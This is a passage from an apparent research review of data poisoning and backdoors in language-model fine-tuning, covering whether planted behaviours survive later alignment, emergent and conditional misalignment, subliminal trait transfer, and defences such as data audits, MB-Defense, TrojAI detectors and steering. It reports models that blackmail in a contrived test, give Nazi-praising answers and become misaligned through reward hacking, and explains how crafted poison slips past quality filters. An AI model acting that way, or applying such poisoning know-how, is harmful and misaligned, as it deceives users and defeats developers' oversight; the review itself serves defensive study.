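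Model size is another confound, and most of the evidence suggests that backdoors may persist more in larger models. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' tests of Qwen models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, larger models lost less of their earlier safety training. If larger models forget less in general, they would also keep more of a backdoor that later training doesn't oppose. In the command experiments, attacks succeeded more often in larger models, though most of that difference was already there after SFT. However, Sanderson and colleagues' clean DPO worked at every size they tested, up to 8 billion parameters. Nothing in the table shows whether training against the poisoned behaviour works as well in models the size of current commercial ones.

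Adapters look less important than the earlier evidence suggested. Sanderson and colleagues planted backdoors by training the full model, then removed them with either DPO, which changed all the weights, or PPO, which changed only adapters. Both methods brought the attack success rate near zero. However, to make up for the adapters, they had raised PPO's learning rate to 16 times the rate they used for DPO. A developer who trained adapters at a lower rate might not get the same result.

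A direct test would start from one poisoned model and train it separately on four datasets of the same size, one for each combination of two properties: whether the data opposes the planted behaviour and whether it contains the trigger. Researchers could match the four runs by how far each shifted the model's ordinary answers, measured by KL divergence, and track the attack success rate throughout. Repeating the test with gibberish and harmful compliance as the planted behaviours would show whether the pattern in the table is real. That pattern currently rests on comparisons between studies that differ in almost everything else.

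### How far alignment training generalises

Even if the poisoned behaviour's survival depends on whether later training opposes it, a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted has to hope that general alignment training does. Whether it does probably depends on how closely the planted behaviour resembles the harms in the alignment data.

A model trained on refusal examples might learn to refuse only prompts of the same type. A developer who tested it only on more prompts of that type wouldn't notice this limit.

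When the poisoned behaviour is complying with harmful requests, a triggered prompt can differ from an ordinary harmful request by only a few words, so alignment training might work on it even if the training generalises only narrowly. An unusual behaviour, such as a particular terminal command, is more likely to survive. Alignment training would have to generalise from conversations about harm to an action that looks like routine technical work, and in the command experiments it did not.

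## Do subtle harms without a trigger last?

In most of the experiments so far, the planted behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger. Poison without a trigger changes the answers every user gets, and there are arguments on both sides about whether it survives later training.

Subtle harms without a trigger may not last, because they appear during ordinary alignment training, which can then correct them. InstructGPT's PPO stage used about 31,000 prompts. If a tenth of the model's answers were harmful, the reward model would score about 3,100 harmful answers in a single pass, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger might never appear. However, training corrects harmful answers only if the reward model scores them lower, which it may not do if they are polite, fluent and only slightly wrong.

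### How mild is too mild?

In the exact solution for KL-penalised training, a reward lead of $\Delta r$ for the better answer divides the odds of the worse one by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. Suppose the poison slants 40% of a model's answers about some company, and the reward model scores the fair answers only 0.1 points higher, which corresponds to a labeller choosing the fair answer about 52% of the time. With $\beta=0.3$, the slanted share falls from 40% to about 32%. A lead of 2.3 points would have cut it to 0.03%. With no lead, it would stay at 40%, however many slanted answers the reward model scored.

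In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this, using ordinary opinions instead of poison. They trained four Llama-3 and Qwen3 base models by SFT on one of two public datasets, then applied PPO with a trained reward model, DPO, or SimPO (a method related to DPO that needs no reference model). At each stage they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

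SFT set the models' stances quickly, and the choice of dataset mattered. On immigration, one dataset raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers by 38 percentage points, while the other barely changed it and raised the supportive share by 15. The later stages mostly preserved these stances. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which fits abortion, where no share moved by more than 13 points, better than climate change, where PPO raised support by 20 points and SimPO by 27.

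Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference datasets take similar positions and differ mainly in style, length and tone. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the pairs favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the supportive share by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO moved it by no more than 2 points whichever side the pairs favoured. Weak contrast in the standard data therefore explains DPO's small effect there but not PPO's, which they attribute to the KL penalty. When they reduced the penalty's weight, $\beta$, PPO moved the stances further.

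This is good evidence that a mild slant from SFT can last through a real reward stage. Poison would probably not last as well, because these stances came from whole datasets and an adversary might control only 1% of the examples. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* planted false beliefs without a trigger, and these also outlasted DPO, but they came from pretraining.

A comparison at a much larger scale suggests the same. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored about the same as the released ones on harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and a coding task that offered a chance to cheat. The team had expected a bigger difference and cautions that the result may not hold for other model families. Gemini's SFT data may also have left little bad behaviour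 for the later training stages to correct, so the result doesn't show that those stages were unable to correct it.

### When narrow training spreads

A harm that stays mild might escape correction, but training on mild harms can also produce severe ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with security holes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with vulnerable code. The models then gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

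Betley and colleagues ran two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned, which suggested that the models were learning something about the apparent intent behind the code and not just how to write it. Dubiński and colleagues later found that training on the educational data could still lead to misaligned answers. When they put test questions in a similar classroom framing, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o models almost never did, and the secure-code models stayed near zero.

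OpenAI's researchers repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* with eight kinds of bad advice, including advice on health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions for each. They graded the models on 44 unrelated prompts under a stricter definition of misalignment. The misalignment rate was 17.7% after training on insecure code and 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice. On average, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, partly because the grader excluded absurd answers.

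Broad misalignment took a lot of bad data, though. In a dataset fixed at 6,000 examples, it appeared when about 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. At 5%, the misalignment score was about zero. An adversary who can plant only a few hundred examples in a large dataset would fall well short of these amounts. Clarke and colleagues' results with risky financial advice also suggest that dilution works better against broad misalignment than against a trigger.

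Broad misalignment may also take a lot of training to appear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) criticises the original study for relying on eight questions per model, and finds that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. A developer who trained at such a low rate might never see the broad misbehaviour, but if the task is writing insecure code, the model would still learn to do it well, which is what an attacker wants.

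### How quickly good examples undo it

OpenAI's researchers then took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers, with four examples per update. One run used secure code and the other used correct health advice.

| Updates | Misaligned answers, secure code | Misaligned answers, correct health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
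| 10 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), recovery took 120 examples, compared with the 6,000 that had caused the misalignment.

The researchers explain the speed by suggesting that the insecure code made the model more likely to answer as one of the nastier characters it had learned to imitate in pretraining, rather than teaching it thousands of new habits. They found a pattern of internal activity that mostly appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters, and this pattern was stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. If much of the harm depends on one such pattern,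 training on good examples from almost any subject should weaken it.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction more widely in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*. They built 12 datasets, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each dataset had good and bad answers to the same prompts. Misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though, training on good answers from most of the 12 datasets brought misalignment close to zero, regardless of which task had caused it.

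This supports the case for correction, since a developer wouldn't need to know what the bad data was about. But after the same amount of retraining, the GPT-4o model that OpenAI had retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The broad misbehaviour had gone, but insecure code may be all the attacker wanted. Rates of some other kinds of misbehaviour had also not fully returned to normal after 180 updates.

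The second limit is that the speed of repair depends on superficial features such as answer length, as Rao and colleagues found. They also tested models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of the misalignment. Emergently misaligned models give harmful answers to harmless questions, but their responses to harmful requests change much less. A preference stage built around refusing harmful requests could therefore train the model mostly on prompts where the misalignment is less apparent.

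The third limit is that the tests used ordinary questions.

### A trigger that nobody planted

Cues from the bad training data can bring the misbehaviour back, as the earlier example of the Python string showed. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In the simplest case, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

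Mixing insecure code with good chat examples produced the same result. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) told it to format its answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rate with that prompt was 31.2%. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o looked well behaved on the standard questions.

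The earlier formula for a backdoor, $p=\sigma(h+v\,t)$, helps to explain this. Let $h$ be the model's general tendency to misbehave, $t$ how closely the prompt resembles the bad data, and $v$ the effect of that resemblance. Training on bad code alone can raise both $h$ and $v$, because either change fits the data. The good chat examples penalise a high $h$, but they barely constrain $v$ because they contain no code. A model trained on the mixture can therefore fit all the data with a low $h$ and a high $v$, and so behave as if it had a backdoor. The subject or format of the poisoned examples acts as the trigger, even though the adversary never chose one.

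Such a trigger is less useful to an attacker than a secret phrase because ordinary users will set it off. That also makes it worse for users, since a coding assistant receives prompts that look like code all day.

Adding good data after the bad had very different results from mixing the two. When the 10,000 good answers came after the insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues present this as misalignment that survived the repair, and some did survive, since the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. But three models answered eight questions 100 times each, so the difference is between about ten misaligned answers and one, each out of 2,400. The later training removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the coding prompt.

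The coding cue multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 7 in Betley and colleagues' original GPT-4o and by about 10 after the repair, though the prompts differed and the second figure is very uncertain. In the model trained on 20% insecure code, the cue multiplied the odds by at least 70. Repair afterwards seems to make misaligned answers rarer with or without the cue, while mixing insecure code with other data concentrates them in responses to prompts that contain the cue. Clarke and colleagues' homeopathic learning is a stronger version of the second effect.

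The mixing experiment ended before any later training, and the repair experiment started with training on only poisoned data. So neither covers the usual order, in which SFT on mixed data comes first and the later training stages follow.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer edits the bad examples to include an instruction to behave badly. This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. When they used the instruction again, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The method is of little use against unknown poison because the developer has to know which examples to edit.

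### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, someone who read the training data closely enough could have found the bad answers. That isn't true of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Subliminal Learning*. In one example, they told a teacher model to love owls, filtered any reference to the trait out of the number lists it generated, and trained a student on them. The student came to prefer owls too. Askin and colleagues add that students picked up misalignment from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and reasoning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original experiments worked reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also succeeded with Qwen2.5-7B.

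Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument explains why a shared starting model should matter. In simplified form, let the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and suppose the teacher then moved a short distance $\delta$ to acquire the trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The part of this step that points along $\delta$ is proportional to

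$$\delta\cdot\big(\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher got its trait from a single gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, there is no reason to expect the same change in the weights to have the same effect.

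Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared start. They trained small base models, mostly with 160 million parameters, on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal. The table gives the share of students that preferred their teacher's animal more strongly than every control model did, and the typical increase in those students.

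| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer happened in every row, occasionally a lot, but it was far stronger when the teacher and student shared a model. Tang and colleagues also got the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so it does not depend on adapters. Part of the signal is how often each number appears. In Pythia, made-up lists that matched only the teacher's number frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the transfer.

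When one model writes instruction data for another, the main risk is that the teacher and student come from the same family. Alpaca, a Llama model with an OpenAI teacher, would probably have picked up little this way. The risk is higher when a company uses its last chat model to write SFT answers for the next one and both start from the same base model. If poisoned data had damaged the older model, the damage might pass to the new one through answers that look fine, even after the company had deleted the original poisoned demonstrations.

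Traits can also pass between models in more ordinary ways. In the next update in its series, the Google DeepMind team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts, varying which model wrote the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, Flash picked up two of its habits, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Flash did not pick up these habits from the answers of several other models. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing 3.1 Pro's answers to those prompts with another model's removed the date habit, but deleting those prompts from the training data had almost no effect.

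The team counts this as evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that inference a little, since they found some transfer between models that don't share starting weights. Still, the student blackmailed more often than its teacher, which copying alone wouldn't produce. A more likely cause is mild versions of the habits scattered through the rest of the data.

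### Which effects have met a reward model

Much of the evidence on whether these harms last comes from further SFT, but the two opening arguments are about the reward stages.

| Effect | Tested through further SFT | Tested through a reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment from bad SFT data | Yes, by OpenAI, Rao and colleagues, and Askin and colleagues | Not in these studies |
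| Conditional misalignment from bad SFT data | Yes, by Dubiński and colleagues | No, as they acknowledge |
| Misalignment passed on by subliminal learning | Yes, by Askin and colleagues | Not in this study |
| Political stances from SFT | No | Yes, by Bhatia and colleagues |

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closest to a full test of misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become broadly misaligned as a result, then gave them safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment vanished from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. This looks like conditional misalignment after safety training with a reward, on a much larger scale than the 0.41%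 that remained after SFT. However, the misalignment began with reward hacking during reinforcement learning, so misalignment caused by poisoned demonstrations might not persist in the same way.

Both opening arguments also assume that the reward model is sound. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one narrow field, and the model became misaligned in others. A learned reward model can acquire the same fault from its training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on preference pairs that favoured harmful answers in a narrow field. These reward models then favoured the harmful answer in 88% to 98% of pairs from other fields. A Llama chat model that learned the same harmful answers through SFT did so in only 54% to 56%, up from 25% before training.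 If someone slipped the same subtly bad advice into both the demonstrations and the preference data, the reward model might be damaged more than the model trained on the demonstrations.

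## Would data checks or audits catch the poison first?

Whether poison survives later training matters less if the developer finds it first. Developers can check the data before SFT, defend the model during training, or examine the finished model before release.

### Records, scores and readers

A provenance record lists where each example came from, who wrote it and who edited it. Developers can store the record with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters even one character. Banerjee, writing on AI integrity for the policy newsletter *The Substrate*, explains that protecting AI systems is in some ways harder than protecting ordinary software because poisoned examples can compromise a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in it.

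Checking a dataset's hash would reveal whether someone changed its answers between download and training. It would not catch harmful answers that a contractor wrote in the first place, or a poisoned dataset whose name is one letter away from a trusted one, a trick called typosquatting. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, warns about typosquatting and adds that no single organisation can fully vet the outside data and models it uses. Provenance records help most once somebody has found a bad example, because the developer can then read everything else from the same source.

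Automatic checks cover far more data than people can read. A quality scorer rates each example for traits such as clear writing, and the developer keeps the highest-rated ones. A safety classifier labels text as harmful or harmless. Quality filtering usually removed most of Yan and colleagues' poison, but a filter that removes odd text would have kept AutoPoison's polite refusals.

### What a spot check can find

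If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and someone reads 1,000 at random, they have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. The chance of missing any given one is 99%, so the chance of missing all 100 is about $0.99^{100}$, or 37%.

The reader must also recognise it. If the reader samples a fraction $s$ of the data, which contains $k$ poisoned examples, and recognises each one with probability $q$, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

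$$1-(1-qs)^k.$$

With $q=0.2$, which might be realistic for a slightly slanted answer, the 63% falls to 18%. The table shows how many examples someone has to read for a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 poisoned examples.

| Size of dataset | If the reader recognises every poisoned example | If the reader recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 (about InstructGPT's SFT prompts) | 380 | 1,900 |
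| 100,000 | 3,000 | 14,800 |
| 9.01 million (Rufus-Air) | 266,000 | 1.3 million |

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed hardly changed as the clean data grew. But the time needed to check every example by hand grows in proportion to the dataset. At one minute per example, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to read 266,000 examples.

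Sampling by contributor makes the poison easier to recognise. If a contractor supplied 300 examples and poisoned 100, a reviewer who reads ten from each contractor will see about three of the poisoned ones. Three answers with the same odd slant are more suspicious than one, and the reviewer can then use the provenance record to find the rest. An adversary can get around this by using many accounts, and many public datasets don't record who wrote each example.

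### Poison that passes a quality filter

In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether quality scoring keeps poison out. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones, discarded the lowest-scoring share and fine-tuned a chat model on the rest. In some runs the poison was openly harmful, and in others they had written it to score well. GPT-4o-mini then rated the model's answers to 330 harmful prompts from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.13 before fine-tuning.

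| Share of data discarded | Harm score, clean data only | Openly harmful examples left | Harm score | Crafted examples left | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | 100 | 4.42 | 100 | 2.55 |
| 30% | 2.28 | 6 | 2.50 | 100 | 2.83 |
| 50% | 2.08 | 6 | 2.29 | 100 | 2.97 |
| 90% | 1.65 | 0 | 1.87 | 91 | 3.30 |

The filter worked well against openly harmful examples. Discarding 30% of the data removed 94 of the 100, and the model trained on the rest scored only a little worse than one trained on clean data.

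Strict filtering made the crafted examples more harmful. Discarding 90% of the data left about 200 examples, 91 of them poisoned, so the poison's share rose from 5% to about 45%. Without filtering, the clean data had diluted the poison so much that the model scored barely worse than the comparison model. Two other models scored 4.01 and 3.43 after training on strictly filtered data with crafted poison, compared with 1.73 and 1.69 for clean data.

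The lesson for defenders is to judge safety separately from quality and to check the data again after filtering. A random sample of 20 of those 200 remaining examples would contain about nine poisoned ones. Recognising them might still be hard, because the crafted examples also scored as less harmful in automatic moderation. The experiment started from finished chat models and ended with the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether later alignment would have repaired the damage.

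### Effects that no single example shows

All these checks judge examples one at a time, and some poison can't be detected that way. In Clarke and colleagues' homeopathic learning, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers, and a reader could study every list without finding anything wrong. The backdoor appeared only after clean lists were added.

In *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda explain that asking a language model to judge each document works well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but detection is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. They cite work in which a student model picked up traits such as political censorship from a teacher model's answers even after researchers had filtered out the obvious examples. Their own method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait in the *Phantom Transfer* data without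 a prior description of it. However, they had both a poisoned and a clean version of that data, and a real developer may have only one.

Simple counting can reveal some patterns that reading misses. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 answers about a company, and 30% of honest answers about similar companies are critical. An adversary replaces 200 of them with critical answers, each reasonable on its own. The number of critical answers rises from about 300 to about 440, nearly ten standard deviations above the expected count. A developer could run such a count on thousands of topics and get few false alarms from chance alone, though some companies attract more criticism for good reasons. The developer would also have to guess what to measure, and such a count would not have found Clarke and colleagues' poison.

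If a poisoning effect depends on the data mixture, the most direct check is to train a small model on the whole mixture, not just the suspicious examples, and test that model. The developer still needs test prompts that bring out the behaviour.

### Planting backdoors as a defence

Developers who can't find the poison may still be able to weaken it during training. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes MB-Defense, which plants several harmless backdoors and then trains them away to try to remove the attacker's backdoor too. Huang and colleagues used a similar idea to protect agents.

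Before SFT, the developer replaces 4% of the data with examples in which one of four invented triggers leads to a string of random words. Because the model learns these backdoors alongside the attacker's, it processes all the triggers in a partly similar way. In Llama 2 7B, the developer's and attacker's triggers caused changes in internal activity that overlapped by 25% to 37%, compared with at most about 0.1% for random directions.

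The developer then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on a prompt $x$ with a normal answer $y$. In the second term, $x_d$ is the same prompt with one of the developer's triggers added, and $y_d$ is the random words. Lowering the second term makes the model more likely to give the normal answer than the random words, even when the trigger is present. Kim and Lee set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1.

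The MB-Defense experiments poisoned 20% of the Alpaca dataset, using four kinds of trigger to produce either abusive answers or baseless refusals. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 36% to 96% on Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B. With MB-Defense, it never exceeded 3.7%, or 8 of 218 test prompts. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, but must control the supervised fine-tuning stage.

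Kim and Lee report that the defenses reduce ordinary performance by less than 7%, but this understates the loss because they compare the defended models with poisoned ones, which the attack had often already damaged. An unpoisoned Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly, while the defended versions averaged about 80%. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 57.8% and about 53%. A developer who can't tell whether the data contains poison would have to accept a similar loss as a precaution.

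The defence also depends heavily on the number of planted triggers. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers cut the attack success rate to 0.5% or less for every attack, but with six the rate ranged from 39% to 97%. Kim and Lee think that too much variety teaches the model to respond specially to anything unusual in a prompt. A developer can't choose the best number by measuring attack success, since that requires the attacker's trigger. But accuracy on ordinary prompts was about ten points lower with six triggers than with four, so a developer might notice that something had gone wrong.

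The attacks were also unusually large, at more than 10,000 poisoned examples each. The results don't show whether the planted triggers would merge as well with a backdoor created with 100 examples.

### Auditing the finished model

A backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, so auditors need more than ordinary tests. The TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, mostly settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works best on small models and when the auditor has clean and poisoned reference models to learn from. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces the bad behaviour. It was arguably the more successful approach as models grew, but it needs much more computing power. Neither approach changes the model, so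 detection does not reduce ordinary performance.

Detectors that worked well in one round of the programme often depended on details of that round, such as the learning rate used to train the models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. Reese and colleagues also found that clean models contain "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from ordinary data that look much like planted backdoors and cause false alarms. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about 50 clean models and have a 10% chance of missing the poisoned one.

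One of their experiments, which bears directly on alignment, tested four detectors on 12 language models with weaker backdoors. The detectors had separated clean from poisoned models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On the weaker backdoors, their performance varied greatly and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. An earlier test on question-answering models had found only a small drop, so weak backdoors are not always much harder to detect.

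Later alignment often weakens a backdoor without removing it, as in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. It could therefore make an audit less reliable while leaving a backdoor that an attacker can still use. This is an extrapolation from the TrojAI experiment, where the weak backdoors came from the initial poisoning rather than later training. Still, it suggests auditing the model straight after SFT as well as before release. An audit only after SFT could miss a backdoor like Lai and colleagues', which was almost absent at that stage and grew during GRPO.

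Having the weights from before and after SFT gives a developer who does both another advantage over an outside auditor. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares these weights to find newly learned behaviour, without needing data that resembles the training set.

### Finding the trigger

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They tested whether an auditor could recover the triggers that activate the backdoors, given the weights and the attacker's aim but not the training data. They argue that the task is impossible without knowing the aim, because every model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a request to answer in Spanish reliably makes a model switch languages.

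The poisoned models were easy to recognize as abnormal. Their scores on a test of truthfulness ranged from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than those of models fine-tuned on clean data. Many random tokens, not just the planted trigger, made them comply with harmful requests, which made the trigger hard to find. Two gradient-based prompt searches found ordinary jailbreaks but never recovered the trigger. A third method, which also measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved in refusal, recovered it 42% of the time. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

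Qin, Hua and colleagues got similar results with triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They knew the bad behaviour and could reconstruct the trigger in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

A developer who finds a model suspicious after SFT may not need to identify the exact trigger. If provenance records exist, the developer can retrain without the doubtful sources. For someone who only downloaded the model, discarding it may be the safest option, since Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean.

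### Steering a model away from its backdoor

Researchers can use activation steering to try to switch off a backdoor while the model is running. Steering replaces the model's internal activity at some layer, a list of numbers $h$, with $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ as the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of prompts. Steering doesn't change the weights, so even someone who had no part in the training can try it.

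In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. One direction, built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, required no knowledge of the trigger, but it worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who knows the trigger could block it or train against it instead.

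Steering can also damage a model in ways that are easy to miss. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can fail to detect harm to a model's written answers. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering models in a random direction raised their compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Someone who steers a model without knowing the trigger may therefore weaken its safety and still leave the backdoor in place.

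### Targeted defences and ordinary alignment

Compared with these methods, ordinary alignment training looks strong when it covers the planted behaviour.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result | Cost to ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean preference training (Sanderson and colleagues) | Clean preferences that oppose the behaviour | ASR near zero for harmful compliance | No extra training if the developer already planned it |
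| MB-Defense | Control of SFT and 128 checked examples | ASR of 3.7% or less | About 5 to 11 points of accuracy |
| TrojAI detectors | The weights, and often reference models | From perfect detection to guessing | None |
| Trigger recovery (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights and the attacker's aim | 42% of triggers with the best method | None |
| Steering (Harabor and colleagues) | The trigger, for the better direction | No better than random without it | Can damage written answers |

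No one has directly compared MB-Defense with clean preference training. Kim and Lee tried plain fine-tuning on their 128 clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 50% in 11 of 16 tests. But fine-tuning on 128 demonstrations is a poor substitute for alignment training, for which Sanderson and colleagues had about 42,500 preference pairs.

The evidence favours combining source checks with ordinary alignment and checking the preference data especially carefully. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor was removed by training on clean preferences, but poisoned preferences could plant a backdoor on their own. Preference poison is also easier to find. In Sanderson and colleagues' attack with about 22 poisoned demonstrations and 425 poisoned pairs, someone who read 1,000 random demonstrations would expect to find at most one poisoned example, but 1,000 random pairs would include about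 ten. All ten would contain the same trigger phrase, so a reader or a simple program might spot the repetition. A trigger that varies from prompt to prompt, like Pathmanathan and colleagues', would be harder to notice.

Alignment training gives much less protection against behaviour it doesn't cover, such as running an attacker's terminal command. Data checks can be unusually effective against this kind of poison, because an ordinary poisoned demonstration has to contain the command. A program could search all nine million of Rufus-Air's examples for commands that download and run code, and a person could then review just the matches. Restricting which commands the finished agent may run would help with anything the search missed.

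In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks at different stages and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely works against attacks from another. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, from careful data sourcing to monitoring after release. MB-Defense could be one layer for a developer who has to use data from people they can't identify and can accept the loss of accuracy. Audits are more useful for raising suspicion than for clearing a model, so a developer whose model passes one still has reason to keep records of where the data came from in case a backdoor appears after release.
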